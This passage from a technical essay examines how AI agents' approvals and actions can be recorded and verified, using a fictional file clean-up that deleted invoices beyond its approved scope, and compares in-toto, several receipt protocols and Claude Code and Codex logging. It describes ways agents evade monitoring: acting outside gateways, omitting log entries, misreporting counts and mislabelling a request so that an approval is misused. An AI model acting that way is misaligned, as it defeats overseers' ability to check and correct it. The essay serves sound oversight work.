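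A mismatch between two logs doesn't show what caused it. In the last case from the invented firm, the agent's signed log contains three emails and the mail gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The reviewer can't reach a verdict on that email until another record identifies the sender, such as a gateway record of which program connected.

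### in-toto and the treatment of commands

Software developers have compared plans with records in this way for about a decade. The in-toto framework checks that each step in building a piece of software went as planned. Its *Specifications* page lists version 1.0 of the specification (in-toto, 2023) as the stable version.

The project's owner signs a **layout**, which lists for each step the expected command, the public keys of those who may perform it, and rules for the files that go in (materials) and come out (products). The layout can require several people to perform the same step and report the same result. Whoever performs a step signs a **link**, a record of the command that ran and the hashes of the materials and products. Before the software is installed, a program checks the links against the layout. The layout corresponds roughly to an approval and the link to an execution record.

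in-toto treats the recorded command as a hint for auditors, so it only warns when that command differs from the expected one. The specification's reasons are that an attacker who has stolen a worker's key can easily fake the command field, and that honest workers add their own options, such as one that turns on coloured output. By default, in-toto doesn't check the return value, which serves as the exit code, either. It relies on the files instead, and the whole verification fails if a file breaks a rule.

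In *Exit code is 0 even on verification failure*, omerlh (2021) reported that the checking program detected a different command but still exited with code 0. Another developer replied that a different command isn't a verification failure. A script that checked only the exit code would have continued without anyone seeing the warning.

A reviewer checking an agent's run needs a stricter rule for commands than in-toto's. in-toto can be lenient because it is designed for workers who aren't malicious and because its result depends on the files. In the clean-up, the person's approval included the option `--older-than 30d`. If the agent ran `--older-than 3d`, a reviewer should fail the run even if it deleted the same files. But in-toto is right to give a matching command little weight, since the clean-up's command matched exactly and the invoices still disappeared.

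By default, in-toto accepts any file that no rule mentions. Its specification recommends that owners end the list of rules with `DISALLOW *` to reject these files, which can otherwise "sneak into the step". A reviewer of an agent's run should likewise treat any change that the manifest doesn't mention as unapproved.

Even that ending would not catch the deleted invoices if the owner put it only in the rules for products, because deleted files aren't among the products those rules check. The owner would need a `REQUIRE` rule for each invoice that had to survive, and the link would have to cover `/srv/invoices`. in-toto also ignores file permissions and timestamps, so it would not detect that an agent had made a private folder public.

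### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, turn much of the review into a formal test that a program can run. In their design, a Gateway allows or denies each action, an Effector carries it out, and a Recorder writes the log. One execution consists of three objects:

- the contract C, which fixes who may act, with which capabilities, under which policy and between which times (t_nb and t_na)
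- the trace T, a set of signed events that shows which event led to which
- the replay context R, which holds the versions of the model, policy and tools, along with the inputs that the agent received

An execution is valid if the records are well formed (WF) and five conditions, called invariants, hold:

PoE(C, T, R) = 1 ⇔ WF(C, T, R) ∧ I1 ∧ I2 ∧ I3 ∧ I4 ∧ I5a

In the table, H is the hash function, and Ver(e, K) = 1 means the signature on event e is valid under key K. The Gateway's key is K_gw and the Recorder's is K_rec. The time t_rec comes from the Recorder's clock, and Fresh = 1 means nobody had revoked the contract by t_rec. The symbol ≺ means "comes before in the chain of causes", and ⪯ also allows the two events to be the same.

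| Invariant | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | One valid authorisation opens the execution, and every effect follows from it | There is one root event a with a.decision = allow, a.contract_hash = H(C), Ver(a, K_gw) = 1, t_nb ≤ a.t_rec ≤ t_na and Fresh(C, a.t_rec) = 1. For every event e with an effect, a ⪯ e |
| I2 | The Gateway allowed each action beforehand, within its scope and while the contract was in force | For every e with an effect there is one g with g.id = e.gateway_ref, g.decision = allow, g.contract_hash = H(C), g ≺ e, g.authorized_scope(e.capability) = 1, Ver(g, K_gw) = 1, t_nb ≤ e.t_rec ≤ t_na and Fresh(C, e.t_rec) = 1 |
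| I3 | Nothing that follows from a refusal has an effect | If d.decision = deny, every later e in the same branch has e.effect_type = none and e.delta_hash = ⊥ (empty) |
| I4 | Nobody altered or reordered the log | e_i.prev_event_hash = H(e_(i−1)) and Ver(e_i, K_rec) = 1, the seal over the log verifies, and the sequence numbers always increase |
| I5a | Each event matches the saved replay context | e.envelope_hash = H(the fields of R needed to replay e) |

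I4 corresponds to verifying the log, I1 and I2 to checking the authorisation, and I3 to looking for refused actions that still had effects. The Gateway is software that applies a policy, so the test covers a person's approval only if the developer makes that approval part of the contract or the Gateway's decision.

I2 is a scope test, like the one for a standing permission, and how strict it is depends on how the developer names the capabilities. As written, it compares the capability with the scope and doesn't use the event's separate resource field. If the clean-up had a capability called "delete files", the deletions in `/srv/invoices` would pass. They would fail only if the capability named the folder, as in "delete files in `/srv/exports`".

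#### What the proof assumes

Rhodes and Kang prove that an execution can pass the test and still break one of the promised guarantees only if one of their assumptions fails. There are seven: nobody can forge signatures, nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, the Gateway is sound, the Recorder is sound, every effect enters the trace, each step declares everything it depends on, and the Recorder's clock never runs backwards. For an attacker with realistic computing power, the probability of success is at most

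negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first term is the chance of breaking the cryptography, which becomes negligible with long enough keys. Longer keys don't reduce the other terms, which are the chances that an effect escapes the trace, that a step has an undeclared dependency, and that the clock fails. If one effect in a hundred escapes the trace, the guarantee still allows at least a 1% chance of error.

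The assumption that every effect enters the trace matters most for the review, because all five invariants test only recorded events. Formally, for every lasting change m there must be an event e such that

Observe(e, m) ∧ Seal(e) < Commit(m)

In other words, the Recorder must have sealed an event describing the change before the change became permanent.

Rhodes and Kang argue that an operator can ensure every lasting change inside the boundary has an earlier event, provided nobody has compromised the Recorder's signing key. The operator gives only the Effector credentials that can make such changes, so every change passes through it. Before each change, the Effector must send the Recorder an event and wait for a sealed acknowledgement.

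The argument is sound, but its condition is hard to meet. On the file server, the operator would have to take the right to delete files away from the agent, its scripts and all staff, including administrators. The operator would also have to change how scripts work, so that the Effector handles each deletion itself. If the Effector simply started `cleanup.sh` under its own account, it would record one event for the start of the script and none for the 217 deletions. A leaked password also breaks the argument, and Rhodes and Kang count this case as part of ε_tc.

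#### The prototype

Rhodes and Kang, who work at AlphaBitCore, tested their own prototype on one machine and ran each timing measurement 1,000 times. The prototype increased the time for a single action from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds (66%) and for a batch of 50 parallel actions from 61.2 to 63.9 milliseconds (4.4%). It added about 2.7 milliseconds in both cases, so the delay matters less in longer jobs. A typical trace of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes after compression, although the saved inputs needed for replay could add ten to a hundred times as much.

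Rhodes and Kang also tried to bypass the Gateway and to alter, reorder or delete events, with 10,000 trials for each kind of attack. The validator rejected every attack and accepted every untouched trace. They note that this follows from the design, because an altered event breaks a hash link and a bypass leaves an event without a Gateway decision. The bypasses they tested appeared in the trace, so the trials don't cover effects that the trace never records.

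### What replay can confirm

Replay can mean loading the saved records and repeating the checks, or running the agent again and comparing the results. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Actions with Receipts*. Their receipts connect each claim in an agent's answer to the passage it cites and to the run that produced it. The receipts don't connect approvals to actions, but checking them raises the same question of whether two valid records belong together.

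Hu and colleagues took valid receipts and replaced one part, such as the claim, the cited passage or the run, with a part from elsewhere. The checks detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions and wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid receipts. A hash comparison should catch every changed byte, so even five misses are surprising, and the researchers don't explain them.

A simpler system that stored the citation and the log separately, linked by a shared run identifier, caught 23% of the swapped claims, compared with 99% for the full receipt. This supports storing the approval's hash in the execution record, even though a shared label such as `ap-0412` would be easier. Removing one of the seven checks reduced detection of the matching attack to between 2% and 6% and didn't change the other results.

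Repeating the checks on saved records took 1.31 milliseconds per run, while running the agent again took 16.88 seconds. Across 30,600 runs with receipts, 10 failed the check of saved records and 46 failed the rerun. Hu and colleagues attribute 22 of the failed reruns to the tools or the environment and 17 to the model or its decision rules. The number of failed reruns was low because the researchers kept the model, instructions and documents unchanged, whereas an ordinary company's files and services change every day.

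A successful replay also does not show that the original records were true. Hu and colleagues trust the software that runs the agent and logs its observations. If that software logged a false observation, the replay would reproduce it. A valid receipt does not mean that the content is right, either. In a separate test on 384 pairs of claims and passages, a reader who relied on valid receipts alone would have accepted 94% of the claims that human judges found unsupported.

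#### When the outside world has changed

Some checks don't depend on the current state of the world. A reviewer can recompute hashes years later from saved files. She can also repeat a policy decision if the receipt identifies the exact rules behind it, as Kaul and colleagues require, and somebody has kept those rules. She must use the version in force at the time, because a newer policy might forbid what the old one allowed.

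Repeating the action can have new effects. If the reviewer ran `cleanup.sh` on the file server in October, it would delete a different set of files, and the three invoices would already be gone. Rerunning a payment could send the money twice. Rhodes and Kang therefore have each tool call read its saved response during a replay, without contacting the service again. The replay can confirm that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded result, but not that the service's response was accurate or that the agent would get the same response today.

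A step can depend on things that always give the same result, things that can be saved in a snapshot, and things that nobody captured. A replay test covers only the first two kinds, and it can't detect an undeclared dependency from the trace.

For the clean-up, the reviewer could restore a backup from just before 14:31 on an isolated machine, set the clock to that time and run the script. If it again deleted 214 exports and 3 invoices, she would have good evidence that the script and the directory link were enough to cause the loss. Before running it, she should check that the restored folder contains the link, because some backup programs leave links out. Without the link, the script would delete only the 214 exports, and she might wrongly conclude that somebody else had deleted the invoices.

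## Who should sign the receipt?

The signer should be a party that can observe the action and has little reason to misreport it. For a payment, that could be the payment service. But nobody outside a company can observe a deletion on its file server, so the company's recorder has to sign the receipt. An outside witness can only expose later changes to that receipt. The approval needs a separate signature, made with a key that only the approver holds.

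### Five possible signers

The further the signing key is from the agent, the harder it is for the agent or its operator to falsify a receipt, but more distant signers usually see less of the run.

| Signer | What it can observe | What it could falsify or omit | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own requests and the tools' responses | Anything | The agent, and anyone whose text can influence it |
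| The runtime, the software that runs the agent and its tools | Every tool call it executes | Anything, if the operator or an intruder changes it | The operator and all code that can read the runtime's memory |
| A gateway run by the operator | Calls that pass through it, and the responses | Anything, if the operator controls the key; it misses calls by other routes | The operator, but not the agent |
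| The service that receives the call | The request and its own changes | Its own part in the action | The service |
| An outside witness | The length and latest hash of the log | It could help the operator show two versions of the log | The witness for the log's history, and the original signer for the content |

An agent that signs its own records can sign false ones. It might be wrong about what a tool did, or it might follow instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. It can also omit actions, and *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that telling an agent to log everything doesn't prevent this.

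*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) measures how much it matters who reports a result. PCM is a protocol for messages in which one agent tells another, for example, that tests passed or a person approved a refund. A claim counts as proven only if somebody other than the sending agent recorded the evidence. Receivers using PCM accepted 10 of 712 false messages, while those using plain A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, accepted all 712 because A2A has no way to check such claims. In the ten errors, the tests had passed but failed after a later change to the code. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, so an independent test might show a smaller difference.

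The name on a key doesn't always show who controls it. In *InterSAGE* (2026), another protocol for agents, each agent has its own key, but a trusted program called the kernel holds it and signs with it. Anyone who disputes a signature has to argue that somebody compromised the kernel.

### Tool Receipts: the runtime signs

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system that checks whether an agent's answer matches what its tools returned. The language model requests a tool call and the runtime executes it. The runtime then creates a receipt and gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the signing key. The receipt contains:

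- an identifier and the tool's name
- a hash of the inputs and a hash of the raw output
- the number of results
- facts taken from the output, such as the sender of an email
- the time and duration of the call
- a signature

The runtime computes the signature as

HMAC-SHA256(identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key)

An HMAC is a code computed from data and a secret key, and the same key creates and checks it. Basu states that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the signature formula leaves out that number and the extracted facts. Under this formula, someone who could edit a stored receipt could change the count from three emails to five, and a checker would notice only by checking the raw output.

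The model labels each statement in its answer by source, such as a tool's direct output or an inference, using categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy. The runtime then compares the statements with the receipts. It can detect a claimed call that never happened, a wrong count, or a claim that a search found nothing when it found something. If the clean-up script had printed "217 files deleted" and the agent had reported 214, NabaOS could have caught the difference, but it would have had nothing to compare if the script had printed nothing.

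Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system detected 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. It detected 94.2% of invented tool calls but only 78.4% of invented sources. The overall figure of 91% doesn't quite fit the detection rates for the six kinds of error, which average about 87%, because each kind was equally common. Basu describes the check for invented calls as a simple lookup but doesn't explain why it missed nearly 6% of them.

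NabaOS does not protect against a dishonest operator, who runs the runtime and holds the key. The operator can create a valid receipt for a call that never happened, or delete a real one. To let the customer check a receipt, the operator would also have to give her the key, and she could then forge receipts too. Neither of them could prove to a third person who had made a given receipt. An ordinary digital signature would solve the problem of sharing a key, but it would not stop the operator from forging or deleting receipts. Basu aims to catch a model's mistakes, and the operator's honesty matters less for that purpose.

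### Gateways: the key leaves the agent's process

A runtime key is also at risk from the agent's side, because any code running in the same process can read the key from memory. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) therefore puts the key in a separate program that relays messages between the agent and its tools. This program removes the key from the settings it passes to each tool server. Its receipts show whether each call succeeded, failed, was rejected by the server before it ran, or was under way when the server crashed. In a test with ten calls of each kind, all 40 receipts verified and no key leaked.

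The relay records only the calls that go through it. An agent with direct command-line access could run `cleanup.sh` without leaving a receipt. If the operator keeps the key in a file, the relay also needs its own user account, or the agent could read the file.

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes the Verifiability-First Architecture, which adds supervision to this arrangement. A local service called the Verifier Stack signs a receipt for each action, recording the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the arguments and result. Small "audit agents" compare the receipts with a written specification of what the agent may do. If an action looks wrong, the system prompts the agent to justify it and can block the agent's tools.

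Over 150 test episodes, this system detected misbehaviour in an average of 11.9 seconds, compared with 21.8 seconds for simpler log monitoring. That is a 45% improvement, but the paper's text gives 12.4%. The text also gives the time to stop the misbehaviour as about 6 seconds and false alarms as under 7%, while the results table lists 9.2 seconds and 9%. These discrepancies make the size of the benefit unclear. The tests didn't cover an operator who tampers with the Verifier Stack.

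A gateway can sign inaccurate records without anyone acting dishonestly. In *CATP*, Zhou (2026) built a signing system for two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The software connecting it to Codex joined a command's arguments with spaces before hashing them, so deleting one file called `old report` would produce the same record as deleting two files called `old` and `report`. Zhou also made receipts with valid signatures that contradicted the log entries they referred to. The checking program accepted five of these until Zhou added the missing comparisons.

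Special hardware can make an operator's signer more credible. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can prove which code it is running, so a customer could check that the operator hadn't modified its recorder. But *AI Identity* (2026) notes that such an environment will run whatever code it receives. The operator would still decide which actions to send to the recorder.

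### Sello: the receiving service signs

*Notarized Agents* gives the signing key to the service that receives the agent's call. Its protocol, Sello, distinguishes the agent's owner, on whose behalf the agent acts, from the operator that hosts it. It works as follows:

1. The agent has an access token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so neither the agent nor the operator can substitute another key.
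2. The agent presents the token with its call. The service checks the token, then performs or refuses the action.
3. The service writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
5. The service submits the receipt to a public log, which returns a proof of inclusion.
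6. The owner searches the log using a hash of the token, checks the proof and the service's signature, and decrypts the receipt.

The operator can't forge these receipts because it doesn't have the service's key. Someone who steals that key could backdate new receipts to before the theft. Sello therefore uses the log's time, not the time in the receipt, to decide whether a receipt came before the service withdrew the key.

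For invoice 4711, the payment service could sign a receipt for the request it received and the result it returned. The receipt would survive even if the operator deleted its own records. Sello has no standard field for an approval hash, so the receipt would cover only the run unless the service added the hash in the optional fields.

Sello would produce no receipt for the clean-up, because the script deleted files on the company's own server and called no outside service. If the company kept its files with a cloud provider, the provider could sign receipts for the deletions. But those receipts would be encrypted to the agent's owner, which here is the company, so the customer who lost the invoices would have to ask the company to decrypt them. *Notarized Agents* suggests encrypting receipts to a regulator as well, and the same method could presumably let a customer read them.

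Receipts take little computing time or storage. Creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. Each receipt occupied 467 bytes, whatever the size of the action, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. These measurements come from a laptop with a simulated log, so they leave out network delays. A service can avoid those delays by answering the agent first and submitting the receipt afterwards, but it could lose the receipt if it crashed in between.

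#### What Sello can miss

The most basic of the weaknesses the paper describes is that calls to services outside the scheme leave no receipts, so an owner who finds an empty log can't tell whether the agent was idle or acted elsewhere. The paper suggests that selected services could send regular "heartbeat" receipts, whose absence would show that somebody was blocking them. But heartbeats wouldn't reveal that the agent had also used a service outside the scheme, because they would continue as normal.

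A service can also collude with the operator and sign a receipt for an action that never happened. If the real action would have involved several services, the missing receipts from the others would look suspicious. If all of them collude, Sello can't detect the fabrication.

A service could also sign an old event again to make it look new. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same service, token, action, input, output and time to the nearest second. This rule could also merge two genuine payments made within the same second if the service gave the same response to both.

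Finally, the log might return only ten of an owner's twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. To rule this out, the owner could scan the whole log, use several independent logs, or require the log to sign a statement that it has returned every matching receipt.

#### Why would a service take part?

Issuing receipts takes the service some work and creates evidence that others could use against it, while the agent's owner gets the main benefit. The paper puts adoption in 2026 at zero and offers three possible incentives. Laws could require receipts, payment systems could pay only services that issue them, or customers could pay more for services that do.

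The payment route seems the most practical of the three, because a payment system could introduce it without new legislation or better-informed customers. But it would cover only services that agents pay through that system. Operators of internal databases and free web services would still have little reason to take part.

### Outside witnesses

A witness is the most independent of the five signers, but it sees only the log's length and latest hash, so its signature can't show whether the clean-up receipt was accurate when the company wrote it. A witness also can't detect the removal of entries added since its last update. In Zhou's tests, an outside copy of the log's state at 400 entries exposed a cut from 600 entries to 350, but not a cut to 550. If the witness received frequent updates, the company would have to falsify the receipt before the customer complained, and perhaps before anyone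 knew that invoices were missing.

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes a way to find witnesses with little extra work. Each time an agent logs in to a service, its request includes the latest hash of the operator's log, so every service the agent uses holds a copy of the hash. A third party that vouched for the actions themselves would have to see them as they happened, and the operator might not want to share that much data. *Notarized Agents* reports that Pipelock, a security gateway for agents, plans such a signer but hasn't released one.

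### The approver's own key

In the clean-up receipt, the recorder uses its own key to sign the statement that `staff-118` approved the action. This is only the server's note that somebody clicked "approve", and an administrator who controls the server could add it without asking anyone. PCM has the same weakness. It requires a person's approval before an agent gets certain powers, but software records and signs the answer. Ghosh acknowledges that anyone with that software's key could grant powers in any person's name, and that witnesses don't countersign these grants.

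The approver can instead sign with a key on her own device, as Schrock also proposes. In Ganesan's design this is a passkey, the kind of key that phones and computers already use for logging in without a password. For a risky action, the process has four steps:

1. The agent asks for the action. A separate program, the authenticator, checks that it falls within the limits that the person has already set.
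2. The authenticator sends a summary of the action to the approver's device.
3. The approver uses her passkey to sign a hash that covers the action, the service and a number that the service will accept only once.
4. The service checks this signature before it gives the agent access.

An administrator can't produce the signature without the approver's key, and nobody can reuse the signature for another action. Ganesan recommends passkeys that never leave one device. In the clean-up receipt, the approval block would gain one field for `staff-118`'s signature over the manifest hash.

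The signature has to cover the action's content, because an agent can choose misleading names. Ghosh describes a flaw in an early draft of PCM that let an agent name a file-read request `refund-81-approved`. A person could approve that harmless request, and the agent could then present the approval as consent to a refund. PCM now also checks which tool and arguments the person approved.

An approver who signs with a passkey can't read the hash she is signing, so she still relies on other software to show her the action accurately. The receipt's reader also has to trust whoever linked the key to the person, since an administrator who can register a new key for `staff-118` can approve actions in that name. Ganesan's threat model excludes people who knowingly approve harmful actions and a compromised identity provider, the system that manages such accounts.

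To reduce approvals given out of habit, Ganesan's design requires individual approval only for listed risky actions and lets a signed standing permission cover the rest, much like Nelson's Delegation Receipt Protocol. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, so nobody has tested whether people would read the summaries.

### When is the operator's signature enough?

A company's own signatures are sufficient for internal review when an engineer wants to know why the invoices disappeared, or a manager wants to know how often agents exceed their approvals. The company has no motive to deceive itself, and both employees already rely on its servers. They mainly need protection from the agent's mistakes, which a recorder outside the agent's process can provide without another organisation's help.

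This isn't true for an internal auditor who suspects the administrator in charge of the signing key. The company can reduce this problem by having a different team run the signer on a separate machine. Ghosh similarly suggests running it under another user account, on another host or in a separate trust domain.

Customers, insurers and courts have less reason to accept the operator's word. They need a witness to show that the receipt wasn't changed later, and evidence from someone other than the operator to check that it was accurate in the first place. An operator-signed receipt can still help them when it goes against the operator's interests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that signing a record commits the signer to its accuracy but doesn't prove the action happened. An operator that signed a receipt showing three deleted invoices could hardly deny the deletions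 later, but a receipt showing no deletions would be much weaker evidence in its favour.

### Comparing receipts from two signers

When an action reaches another organisation, both sides can sign a record of it. In Signet, an open-source project, the receiving tool server has signed its responses since version 0.4, according to *Notarized Agents*, but that paper's comparison table lists Signet as lacking this feature. *AI Identity* recommends that when one company's agent delegates work to another's, both companies keep consistent records that a reviewer can match.

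For invoice 4711, the reviewer could compare the company's receipt with one from the payment service. Both need a shared identifier, such as the idempotency key, and a hash of the request that both sides compute in the same way. Suppose the approved amount is 500:

| Company's receipt | Payment service's receipt | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sent 500 | Received 500 | The payment request was genuine, or both receipts are wrong |
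| Sent 500 | None | The request got lost, the service or its log omitted the receipt, or the company invented the payment |
| None | Received 500 | The agent used another route, the company's recorder missed the call, someone else used the credentials, or the service invented the request |
| Sent 500 | Received 5,000 | Software changed the request on the way, or one side recorded it wrongly |

*Notarized Agents* recommends a similar comparison between an agent's own activity log and the services' receipts. It concludes that if the agent claims a call that has no receipt, either the agent is lying or the service is colluding. That leaves out innocent explanations, such as a lost request or an incomplete search of the log, so the reviewer should treat the mismatch as a reason to look for more evidence.

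Matching receipts are most convincing when the two signers observed the action separately. A gateway may have only the payment service's report that a payment succeeded. If that report is wrong, both receipts will contain the same error. Maxwell acknowledges this limit and doesn't try to detect tool servers that report false successes. Even two correct receipts may not show whether the agent did what it was supposed to do. *RAILS* (2026), a design for settling transactions between agents, acknowledges that a trace can be authentic even though the agent didn't fulfil its obligation, as when it pays the right amount to the wrong supplier.

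If both receipts are wrong, the reviewer needs a third source, such as the supplier's bank statement. Without one, she can't detect the error, but the signatures still identify who vouched for each receipt if someone discovers the error later. In the clean-up case, she could compare the recorder's receipt with the nightly backup list. If the company runs both systems, matching records make a fault in one system less likely, but they don't protect the customer if the company altered both records.

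## What do agent products record about approvals and runs today?

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, can each log a person's approval and the end of the run under a shared identifier, so a reviewer can match the approval to the run. Neither logs a hash of the approved content or a full list of what the run changed. The company that runs the agent collects the events, so an outsider has to trust that company's records.

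Both products can export events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that programs send out about their own operation. The export is off by default, so a company that has never changed the settings may have no central record of its approvals.

### Claude Code

Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists two relevant events. Claude Code sends `tool_decision` when a person or a rule accepts or rejects a tool call, and `tool_result` when the tool finishes. If Claude Code had run the clean-up, the main fields might look like this:

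```json
[
  {
    "event.name": "tool_decision",
    "tool_name": "Bash",
    "tool_use_id": "toolu_7f3a",
    "decision": "accept",
    "source": "user_temporary",
    "tool_parameters": {
      "full_command": "./cleanup.sh --older-than 30d"
    }
  },
  {
    "event.name": "tool_result",
    "tool_name": "Bash",
    "tool_use_id": "toolu_7f3a",
    "success": "true",
    "duration_ms": 12000,
    "tool_parameters": {
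      "full_command": "./cleanup.sh --older-than 30d"
    }
  }
]
```

If the agent ran the script twice, each run would have its own `tool_use_id`, so the reviewer could tell which one the person had approved. The events include the command only if someone has also turned on logging of tool details. A permission decision can change a command while accepting it, so it is useful to compare the command in the two events.

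Neither event identifies the contents of `cleanup.sh`, so the events would look the same if a colleague edited the script while the agent waited for an answer. Claude Code does log one kind of content hash. After a successful `git commit`, the result event can include the commit's identifier, which Git computes from the saved files and their history, but this identifies what the run produced rather than what the person approved.

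The clean-up would count as a success. A failed call also gets an error category, such as `ShellError`. A rejected call has a decision event but no result event. An accepted call without a result event is ambiguous, because the process may have crashed or its telemetry may have been lost.

Anthropic directs security teams to the result event for "Commands run and files touched", but that event can only show files named in the tool's arguments. That works for Claude Code's own editing tool, which takes a file path. The clean-up command doesn't contain the path to `/srv/exports` or `/srv/invoices`, so neither folder would appear in the events.

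Claude Code's beta tracing feature could add some detail. When it is on, Claude Code passes a trace identifier to the shell commands it starts, and a script written to use that identifier can add its own records to the same trace. Someone would have to change `cleanup.sh` to record each deletion, and the reviewer would then be relying on records the script itself produced.

#### Whether a person decided

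A reviewer also has to read the `source` field, since "accept" can mean that a rule allowed the call. Suppose a developer in the terminal chooses "don't ask again" for the clean-up on Monday. Monday's event has the source `user_permanent`. On Tuesday the saved rule allows the clean-up without a prompt, and that event has the source `config`. The same value covers company policy, command-line options and tools that Claude Code treats as safe. The event doesn't show which of them applied, so the reviewer can't trace Tuesday's run back to Monday's choice from the events alone.

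In sessions without the interactive terminal, Claude Code labels both events `user_permanent`, as though the developer had answered twice. The label `user_temporary` is also ambiguous, because it can mean either a single "yes" or permission to read or edit files for the rest of the session.

The events identify the person who signed in. If the company connects with an API key or through another firm's cloud platform, the events contain only an installation ID and a session ID, unless the company adds the user's name.

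#### Protection of the events

Administrators can lock the address Claude Code sends its events to, so that a developer can't redirect them, but the developer can still turn the export off unless a separate setting is also locked. Events are numbered in order, so a gap might show that something is missing. However, the count restarts from zero with each new process, so a resumed session can contain the same number twice.

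These measures help a company keep track of its own developers, but they don't help the customer who lost the invoices, because the company's administrators control the settings and the stored events.

### OpenAI Codex

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally runs commands on a developer's machine in a sandbox that limits writing to the current project folder and blocks the network. Codex asks for approval when a command needs more access. If `/srv/exports` were the project folder, the sandbox would presumably have stopped the script from deleting the invoices, unless the person had approved running it outside the sandbox.

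Codex logs events with nearly the same names as Claude Code's, `codex.tool_decision` and `codex.tool_result`, and both contain a `call_id`. The decision can be "approved", "approved for session", "denied" or "abort", so a reviewer can distinguish a one-time approval from one for the whole session. Claude Code's `user_temporary` doesn't always allow this. The result event includes the duration, whether the call succeeded and part of the output. If the clean-up script had printed the name of every deleted file, some of those names might appear there.

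An approval in Codex's log may have come from another AI agent, because a setting called Auto-review has a reviewing agent answer eligible approval requests in the user's place. Since March 2026, Codex's code has labelled these decisions `automated_reviewer` instead of `user`. A company that claims a person approved every deletion could not count them as human approvals.

Both products export events with a delay, so if the machine failed early in the run, the approval event could be lost along with the result. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex sends events in batches and sends any remaining ones when it shuts down. Claude Code sends its events every five seconds by default. A receipt system avoids this loss by storing an opening entry before the script starts.

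#### How OpenAI uses the logs

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's own security team combines these events with ordinary security software, which reports that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to reach the network. When that software raises an alert about Codex, an AI system reads the Codex events to find the original request, the approval decisions and the tool results, then passes its analysis to the security team. The team decides whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or a reason to investigate further.

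For the clean-up, the security software could supply the missing information about `/srv/invoices`. Someone would still have to match its file records to the right `call_id`, probably by process and time. This is less reliable than matching by hash, because they could mix up two commands running at the same moment.

Logging also has to cover every agent. OpenAI was still expanding its internal monitoring system when two AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed it in July and August 2026, Soni and Mehraj reported for Reuters.

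#### The copy that OpenAI keeps

Business customers can also download records from OpenAI's Compliance API. According to OpenAI's *Governance*, the records include the prompts, Codex's responses, the user, the time and the model. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, and they don't cover work done with an API key.

Unlike the telemetry, these records start out at OpenAI, not at the company that ran the agent. If the operator altered its own logs, someone could compare them with OpenAI's copy. But the clean-up ran on 14 September, so if the customer asked about the invoices in November, OpenAI's copy would be gone, and the operator would have held any surviving export for weeks.

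OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* calls the exported files "immutable". Someone who receives a copy from the operator needs a signature or hash from OpenAI to confirm that it is unchanged.

### The two products compared

| | Claude Code events | Codex events | Codex compliance exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier shared by approval and run | `tool_use_id` | `call_id` | None listed for tool calls |
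| Hash of the approved content | No | No | None listed |
| Exit state | Success or failure, with an error category | Success or failure | None listed |
| Touched resources | Only files named in the arguments, if the company logs tool details | Only what the arguments or output happen to show | None listed |
| Check by an outsider | No | No | OpenAI holds a second copy for up to 30 days |
| Date of the documentation | Undated, covers version 2.1.269 | Undated, one page mentions version 0.134.0 | Undated |

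These findings agree with Kodathala and colleagues' audit of ten agent runtimes.

### GitHub and Microsoft Copilot

With GitHub's coding agent, the main human decision comes after the run. The agent works on a separate copy of a software project and proposes its changes in a pull request, which a person reviews before anyone adds the changes to the project. GitHub stores the identifier of the reviewed commit with the review. Because that identifier is a hash, the approval refers to one exact version of the files, and anyone with a copy of the project can recompute the hash. This is close to the link a receipt needs, but it covers only the files in the project. If the agent also deleted invoices on a file server during the run, the commit would not show the deletion.

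As of 2025, Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistant listed the files and other resources that Copilot had used to answer a user, but not the text of the conversation. The list identifies some of the resources a run touched. It provides little information about approval, because Copilot generally reads files under the user's existing permissions, without anyone approving each file.

### Google Cloud's link between approval and access

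Google Cloud already links approvals to later actions in a setting unrelated to AI agents. Its staff sometimes need to see a customer's data, for instance to fix a fault the customer has reported. Customers can use a service called Access Approval to require Google to ask first. The request names the resource and the reason, and an approval expires after a set time.

When an employee then opens the data, a second service, Access Transparency, writes the customer a log entry containing the time, operation, resource and reason. Its `accessApprovals` field links the entry to the approval by listing the requests that authorised the access, such as `projects/123/approvalRequests/abcdef12345`.

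The customer can follow this name to the request and compare the approved resource with the one the employee opened. If the clean-up had a record like this, the reviewer would see an approval for `/srv/exports` beside an entry for `/srv/invoices`. One approval can cover several accesses until it expires, so the comparison tests whether each access stayed within the approved scope, as it would for a standing permission.

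The field contains a name, not a hash, so the link alone wouldn't reveal a later change to the request. Google lets customers sign their approvals with their own key, which makes such a change easier to detect. It also helps that the customer approves, Google acts, and the customer can read both records, whereas in the clean-up the company did all of this itself. But only Google writes the access log, so the customer still depends on Google to record every access.

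### Asqav, an add-on library

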